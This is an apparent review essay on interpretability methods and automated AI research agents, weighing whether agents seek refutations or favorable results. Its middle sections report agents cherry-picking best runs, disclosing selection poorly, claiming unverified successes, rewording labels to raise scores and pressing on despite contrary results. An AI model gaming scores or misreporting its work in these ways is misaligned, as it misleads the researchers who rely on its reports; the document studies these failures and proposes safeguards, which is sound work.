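The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Mahale's circuits scored 0.015, so it seems natural to conclude that they are not interchangeable.

I don't think the test supports so strong a conclusion. Two noisy copies of the same mechanism, each failing at random on 5% of prompts, would also have a kappa of about zero. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' results, the circuits for the four larger models were right 88 to 96% of the time on average. If their errors were independent, pairs of circuits would agree on about 79 to 92% of examples, close to the observed range of 78 to 93%. By Mahale's measure, those circuits might look unrelated too, even though the other tests point to one mechanism.

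Another difficulty is that the accuracy of Mahale's circuits ranged from 51% for the smallest to 95% for the largest. If an answer counted as right whenever the circuit preferred the correct name to the other one, 51% is close to guessing. A circuit that guesses hasn't captured any mechanism, so it can't count as having captured a different one from its neighbor.

The copying results don't settle Mahale's case either, because Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly kept the settings fixed and varied the words, while Mahale varied the settings. A better test would be to apply their method to Mahale's circuits by taking circuits of one size that perform the task well, keeping the connections most of them share, and checking whether those connections perform the task on their own.

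*The Parliament in the Model* proposes a similar general remedy, running the software under many settings and keeping the connections that appear in more than half of the results. This should remove a lot of noise, but it can fail badly when a network has backups. In the network with A and B, suppose half the runs return only A and half return only B. Neither appears in more than half, so the consensus circuit is empty.

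Researchers can also make the opposite mistake, because a circuit that works on all the examples may be two mechanisms joined together. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested standard methods on mixtures of two tasks that a model handles through distinct mechanisms. The methods returned a single circuit that reproduced the model's behavior well. The paper proposes sorting the examples into groups before looking for circuits.

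### Whether there has to be one right answer

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions the assumption behind all of this, that a network has a correct decomposition to find. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without asking which is the true level of description. They can treat a neuron's firing as a simple step in one explanation and use ion channels to explain the firing itself in another. Williams and colleagues think networks may be similar, and that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose, a position called explanatory pluralism.

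On this view, some apparent faults in sparse autoencoders may not be faults. A small dictionary with one latent for "dog" and a large one with a latent for each breed could both be right, at different levels of detail.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) discusses constructive empiricism, a related position from the philosophy of science. A constructive empiricist can use latents to predict and control a model without claiming that they are the model's real concepts. The technical literature also gives pluralists some support. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation as a simpler causal model whose output stays close to the circuit's. By that definition, a circuit always has at least one interpretation, itself, and changing the level of detail produces others, so no interpretation can be unique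 unless researchers first fix the level of detail.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic about finding a definite explanation. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that an explanation's faithfulness to a model is well defined. Méloux and colleagues reply that a realist who wants the true algorithm still needs evidence that singles it out, and that a pragmatist who cares only about usefulness still needs controls, because a usefulness benchmark can also give good scores to an explanation of a random network.

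Pluralism weakens the objection that interpretability lacks ground truth. If no single decomposition is correct, researchers can't be faulted for not finding one, and they can compare decompositions by what people can do with them, as Google DeepMind's team now prefers.

But pluralism doesn't excuse every disagreement between analyses. Two maps of different scales don't contradict each other about where a river runs. "The behavior depends mainly on early layers" and "the behavior depends mainly on late layers" imply different results from editing the late layers, and an experiment can check them. Judging analyses by their use also requires a way to measure how useful they are. Nobody yet has one for detecting hidden long-term goals, and success on other tasks may not carry over.

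### What agents could search for

The lack of ground truth limits automated agents when they have to choose among decompositions that pass a fair test. They can reject one that fails without knowing the right answer, as random baselines and counterexamples to labels show. Models with planted answers, such as synthetic activations and compiled programs, provide a basis for choosing, but only where someone has already decided what the units are.

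For ordinary models, the most useful task for an agent may be to take two explanations that have passed every existing test and search for an intervention on which they predict different results. The agent would then run the intervention and check which prediction was closer to the network's output. This task needs no ground truth about the units, is simple to score, and rewards new kinds of test instead of repetitions of old ones.

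The explanations would have to be precise enough to predict the results of interventions, and "previous-token head" and "early layers, distributed" are too vague for that. Competing explanations that use different units, such as neurons and dictionary latents, would also need a common form of test. One option is to change the activations directly and compare the output with each explanation's prediction, as in the colored-shapes example, where the test turns a red square blue.

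If a long search finds no intervention that distinguishes two explanations, they may be equivalent for every practical purpose. But the agents may instead have missed the right experiment, and copies of one model would probably all miss it.

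## Whether AI researchers look for refutations or for explanations

An agent can search for an experiment that distinguishes between two explanations, but it will do so only if somebody asks it to or rewards it. The incentive objection to the cheap-labor argument is that hardly anyone will do either. Journals tend to prefer a paper that explains how a model does something to one that reports a failed explanation. A company that relies on an interpretability tool gains little by showing that the tool doesn't work. Agents follow their instructions and scoring rules, as the labeling agents did when they reworded labels to get a higher score instead of testing them. More labor would then produce more explanations, but the share of effort spent on refuting them would stay just as small.

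### Keeping the best result

If the objection is right, research agents should tend to keep favorable results and drop the rest. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for this in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that run a research project and write the paper. They invented a task that could not have been in any model's training data. Each example is a row of colored symbols, and a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red", determines whether the row is valid. The systems had to build a classifier that learned the rule.

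Luo and colleagues tested whether the systems trained on the test data. They flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so a classifier that had learned the rule perfectly would match only 80% or 70% of them. A higher score would have suggested training on the test data, but they found that neither system had done this.

In another experiment, Luo and colleagues gave the systems a list of 20 datasets under random names, each with the best previous score, and asked them to choose four. The systems tended to choose datasets with high previous scores or the first few on the list. Luo and colleagues had given the easier datasets higher scores, so choosing high scores leads to easy tests. But the systems did not pick the datasets on which their own methods did well.

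The clearest support for the objection came from the step that decides which experiments go into the paper. In both systems, this step had access to the test results and favored experiments with strong test scores, even when their training or validation scores were weak. Hiding the test results from this step would probably remove the bias. Using a more honest language model might not, because the designers built the bias into the selection step.

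Readers of the finished paper are unlikely to notice such flaws. When Luo and colleagues had a language model judge whether projects contained them, it was right 51% of the time from the paper alone and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) found in *Autonomous Research Agents* that, of 24 research systems, 83% had released their code but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run.

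Newer agents also select favorable results. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes InnovationEval, a case study in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best one for each dataset. They disclosed this in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained without the selection that went beyond the task's rules. Agents also sometimes make claims without testing them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study of more than 25,000 agent runs that found such claims in about half of the reasoning traces it analyzed.

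In *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, Chen (2025) gave eight small tasks, such as loading a dataset or training an image model on a little data, to an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent reported success on all eight, and Chen could verify none. This result is weaker than it looks, because verification required a finished run and the right files in a particular logging system, which the agent did not have to use. It may have done some of the work without logging it. The model also dates from 2024. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) found stronger evidence when they audited 75 AI-written papers from five systems. For the worst system, the reported scores passed verification in only 42% of the papers.

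Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, tries to estimate how much AI systems would amplify publication bias. The starting point is the gap between how often a field's papers report success and how often the findings hold up. In psychology, if 92% of published hypotheses appear successful and 36% replicate, the gap is 0.56. An AI system then searches this literature, summarizes it and evaluates the ideas that result. Chauhan assumes that these steps overweight positive evidence by factors of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2:

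1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 2.18

Chauhan calls the factors first-order estimates rather than measurements, and shows that lower ones would give 1.52 or 1.33. A bigger problem is that the model requires every factor to be at least 1, so no step can correct the bias. If good criticism at the evaluation step gave it a factor of 0.5, the product would be 0.91 and the system would slightly reduce the bias. The estimate therefore can't show whether AI research amplifies publication bias, because the answer is built into the model. It also doesn't include a figure for interpretability.

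### Agents that dropped their best claims

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of agents working on open questions, found nearly the opposite of what the objection predicts. The researchers gave the central questions of two unpublished conference submissions to agents built on Claude Opus 4.8, one question per agent. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for language model calls, and separate credit for GPUs. It had to write a paper good enough for a leading machine learning conference, and one of the original authors graded the result.

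One question, itself about decomposition, was whether a language model's personality can be split into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model that predicts from tables of data has become less accurate on new data.

Before sharing any results, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed their collaborators. Seven of 11 expected p-hacking (trying analyses until one looks significant) or cherry-picking, and four expected the agent to misreport or lie about an experiment. But the researchers found no evidence in the logs and code that the agents had hidden or misrepresented anything to support a more attractive conclusion. Subagents did misstate results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to double-check them, caught all five errors.

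The agents instead gave up their most marketable claims. The personality agent planned to show that trained traits carry over to untrained behaviors, but dropped this claim after an early test found no effect. It later compared its method with a rival method that had the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. The detector agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the requested kind could exist.

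The graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa, who graded the personality paper, found the choice of traits arbitrary and the training texts small and poorly justified. The agent trained the model on text full of words typical of each trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting such words. It compared its trait directions only with random ones. Africa wanted a comparison with the weight change from fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, which is a harder baseline to beat, as the soft-frozen dictionary was for autoencoders.

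The detector agent used real tables but mostly changed them artificially to simulate new data. Viet Nguyen, who graded its paper, agreed from experience that the signals it had tried don't work. But Nguyen objected that the agent had concluded no signal could work because a few had failed, and called this "proof by example". So the agent's individual refutations were probably right, but its general one was unsupported.

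The agents had the means to run better tests. Both left more than half of their language-model budget unspent, and the personality agent settled on a method after five hours, though it had planned to explore for 42. AI reviewers also warned them about many of the problems that the graders later raised. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. *Into the Unknown* (2026) describes the same habit on other open problems. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol saw that its method beat the baseline on one split of the data but lost on the full dataset, and it went ahead with the paper anyway.

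This is evidence against the prediction that agents will hide unwelcome results, but it doesn't show that they seek refutations. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report failure, which may have favored negative results, because a negative result is easier to finish than a working method. Some of the collaborators thought settling on a negative result so early was similar to reward hacking. On that reading, agents do what their task makes easiest, which is to keep the best run when there is a score to raise and to settle for a claim they can defend when they only have to produce a paper.

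Two questions are also a small sample. The team repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol, which registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result, again from experiments that were too small.

### What a weak refutation is worth

Large numbers of honest refutations from weak tests could do nearly as much damage as large numbers of false explanations. Suppose agents test 100 proposed methods, half of which work, and their test passes only 20% of the working methods and 5% of the useless ones. The agents will report failure for 40 working methods and 47 or 48 useless ones, so nearly half of their refutations will be wrong. If the test passed 90% of the working methods, only about a tenth would be wrong.

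Repeating a poor test on fresh data would help, but agents that reuse the same small dataset will mostly repeat the same mistake. Meanwhile, researchers may abandon methods that work, or learn to ignore refutations, including valid ones.

Negative claims matter especially in the dispute over units, because a critic who argues that features leave something out has to show that a network has learned something that no direction represents, like the chess program's rule for knights. A careless search can easily seem to show this. An agent could try 40 handwritten positions, find no direction and report that none exists.

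Agents can also produce false refutations by accident, as Claude did when a bug kept Chanin's experiment from testing anything, or by not trying hard enough. If an agent reported that a safety monitor's features had no effect, a reader couldn't tell whether the result was real, the test was broken, or the agent had made too little effort.

A positive control would guard against poor tests, bugs and low effort. Before trusting a report that nothing happened, researchers could plant an effect of known size in the same experiment and check that the agent finds it. For the chess program, they could add a direction for some simple rule and see whether the agent's search finds it. The agent shouldn't know which effects are planted, or it could work hard only on those.

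### An automated interpretability lab

Mechanist (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) automates interpretability research with four agents that propose hypotheses, run experiments, check the results and decide what to revise. The hypotheses it rejected would be good evidence on whether agents look for refutations, but the paper doesn't report how many there were, and its four case studies all present positive findings.

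When an experiment supports a conclusion, the workflow's checking agent tests whether the conclusion holds up with other methods, datasets or models, but it has no corresponding test for a refutation. A result that isn't yet reliable and robust goes back for revision, and the loop continues until the conclusions are good enough or the budget runs out. The system's long-term memory keeps established findings, unresolved questions and unexplored directions, but the paper mentions no record of refuted hypotheses.

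The missing count of failed versions matters because each revision gives a false hypothesis another chance to pass. If each version independently has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Robustness tests should lower the 5%, but a reader who doesn't know how many versions failed can't judge how surprising it is that one passed.

One case study shows what a more determined search for refutations might have tried. Mechanist identified an attention head in Pythia-1B that supposedly handles other people's beliefs. In a typical prompt, James believes the World Cup final is in Los Angeles, and the model has to complete "James thinks the final is held in". Switching off the head cut accuracy from 86% to 34% but had little effect on ordinary text or on questions about where the final really is.

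A simpler explanation is that the head copies whatever followed a similar phrase earlier in the prompt, as the copying head does in the "Harry Potter" example. This would also produce "Los Angeles", without representing beliefs. The reported controls, which switch off random heads and random weights, show that this head matters but not what it does. An agent could test the copying explanation by replacing James's belief with a repeated sentence that has nothing to do with beliefs. If switching off the head did as much damage there, "belief" would be the wrong label for it.

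Wang and colleagues also evaluated how reliably Mechanist runs experiments. They gave it the main claims of 16 recent interpretability papers, without the papers, and had it design its own tests. Human experts scored its work between 83% and 92% on four aspects of quality, about 9 to 13 points above Claude Code. But the claims all came from published papers, so a system that tends to confirm any claim it is given could have done well. Mixing in false claims would show whether Mechanist can also refute them.

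Mechanist seems more likely to build on existing kinds of features and circuits than to look for flaws in them. It draws its ideas from a database of about 13,000 interpretability studies and its experiments from a library of 32 established methods, including sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery. In another case study, it searched the labels of an existing feature dictionary for a DNA model and found a latent associated with helices, a common shape in proteins. Strengthening this latent raised the predicted helix content of the resulting proteins from 44% to 57%, while strengthening a random latent did not. The result is useful, but the task did not require the system to test whether the dictionary was the right decomposition.

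### When people report a refutation

Human researchers sometimes publish results that count against their own methods. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team released an update on its work with sparse autoencoders, with "negative results" in the title. The team had put a lot of work into the method, since it had published one of the largest open collections of sparse autoencoders the year before.

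The team had tried to use latents to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, and tested the detectors on kinds of prompts missing from their training data. Simple classifiers that used the activations directly did better than classifiers that used latents. Training new autoencoders on chat data only narrowed the gap. The team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and in December 2025 it announced the broader turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

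This was a much better refutation than those from Kirgis and colleagues' agents, because the team compared its method with a strong, simple alternative on a practical task and tested both on unfamiliar data. But it refuted only a claim about usefulness. A dictionary could contain exactly the network's own units and still perform worse than a classifier trained for the task.

The case also suggests that the incentive objection is too broad. Researchers can build a reputation on a surprising result against a popular method. Heap and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues and Ma and colleagues all published such results. Even an AI-written paper can earn credit this way. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes four attempts at autonomous research. Only one produced a paper, which was about a method for detecting jailbreaks. An AI reviewer said that paper's originality lay in its "rigorous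 deconstruction" of an existing method.

Few people would read a paper about a routine failure, such as one more circuit that didn't hold up on new prompts or a hundred latents with slightly wrong labels. But if features and circuits are the wrong units of analysis, the first sign might be an unusual number of these small failures. Agents could collect them with little effort if researchers had a reason to record them.

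### Paying for good refutations

The obvious remedy is to pay for refutations, either with money or with an agent's training reward. A flat payment for each one would encourage the weak kind. A better scheme would pay 1 unit for a refutation that survives an independent check and charge c units for one that doesn't. An agent that thinks its refutation has probability p of surviving then expects to gain

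p − c·(1 − p)

which is positive only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). With c = 3, an agent should submit only refutations in which it has more than 75% confidence. The scheme would also need to pay for strong tests that a claim passes, since otherwise agents would avoid claims that are probably true. And it depends on somebody being able to do the independent check, which is easy for a label that fails on a given passage and hard for a claim about the right units.

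Separate critic agents have a better record than self-criticism. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that was searching for a code with as many words as possible. The agent had rediscovered a public code and would have claimed to beat a record of 215 words, but a separate auditing step found a leaderboard that already listed codes of up to 223 words. The auditor downloaded and verified the largest one, and the final report claimed only a tie. In interpretability, MechEvalAgent, the critic built by Bai and colleagues, caught real problems that human reviewers had missed.

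Critics do little good if the researcher can ignore them. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision, yet the agents kept polishing the same papers. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside AI reviewers. A critic probably needs the power to stop a project or restart it. But a critic that rejects everything is no use either, and since both papers were bad, the study can't show whether these reviewers would have recognized a good one.

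Preregistration, which means fixing the hypothesis and analysis before seeing the results, addresses selection more directly. Chen's EviBound system enforces a mechanical version of it. Before an agent runs anything, three other agents must approve a list of the files and results that would count as success. Afterward, a program checks that the run finished and the files exist. Two of eight tasks failed verification when the system used only the second check. When it used both, seven passed, and it blocked the eighth before it ran because its list was malformed.

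These checks stop an agent from reporting a run that never happened. They wouldn't have caught Chanin's bug, where the code ran but didn't test the idea. They also depend on the standard the agents set. In Chen's sample plan, the model's error may lie anywhere from 0 to 5, which might let a very poor model pass. So a preregistered refutation should also state how large an effect the test could detect, and include a positive control to confirm it.

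### Betting against a hypothesis

Even a preregistered test can mislead if an agent keeps running new tests until one gives a significant result. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a system designed to deal with this problem. One agent proposes a test of the hypothesis, and another runs it and returns a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no effect. An agent that stopped at the first p-value below 0.05 would have the same problem as Mechanist's revision loop, with a 40% chance of a false success in ten independent tries.

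POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value. Its formula has an adjustable setting, and the paper's main example fits this version:

e = 0.5 / √p

If there is no effect, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and e averages exactly 1. An e-value is therefore like the payout on a fair $1 bet that there is an effect. POPPER multiplies the e-values from successive tests, which is like betting all the winnings from each test on the next. A gambler in a fair game has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20, even if they use earlier results to choose the next bet and stop whenever they like, provided they place each bet before seeing its result. POPPER can therefore keep testing until the product reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false success.

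The example concerns the hypothesis that a gene called ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signal:

| Test | p-value | e-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the proteins physically interact? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Are the genes active in the same tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.67 |
| Do variants that change ZAP70's activity also affect the pathway? | none | 0.5 | 1.3 |
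| Do rare variants of ZAP70 go with related immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23 | 30.8 |

The third test returned no p-value, and POPPER seems to have counted it as p = 1, judging by the final product. The product is still above 20, so POPPER accepts the hypothesis. Huang and colleagues found that POPPER validated hypotheses about as well as nine biostatisticians and computational biologists, and took roughly a tenth of the time.

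The guarantee holds only if every test is relevant to the hypothesis. If ZAP70 does not regulate interleukin-2, then "no effect" must be true in each test. The second test looks doubtful by this standard, since two genes can be active in the same tissues just because both belong to immune cells. Without that test, the product would be only about 6. POPPER has a language model check each test for relevance, but no statistical correction can fix a test that measures the wrong thing. Such a system would count high label scores for random networks as strong evidence that a dictionary had found real features.

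POPPER tries to refute the claim that there is no effect, so it controls how often agents confirm something false. This is a different error from the one that weak refutations create. A hypothesis that never reaches the threshold of 20 is only unconfirmed, and treating it as refuted would repeat the detector agent's mistake.

To control false refutations, researchers would have to reverse the bet and start by assuming that the published claim is true. Suppose the label "previous-token head" means that head 2.6 favors the previous token in at least 80% of texts. An agent could start with $1, multiply it by 2.5 for each new text in which the head favors another token, and multiply it by 0.625 for each text in which the head favors the previous one. At a true rate of 80%, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1, so the bet is fair. At the 42% that Haklay and colleagues measured,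 the agent would typically reach $20 after about ten texts. But the 80% standard is invented, and if the label required only 10%, the threshold that Tigges and colleagues applied in their test, the same texts would give no reason to reject it.
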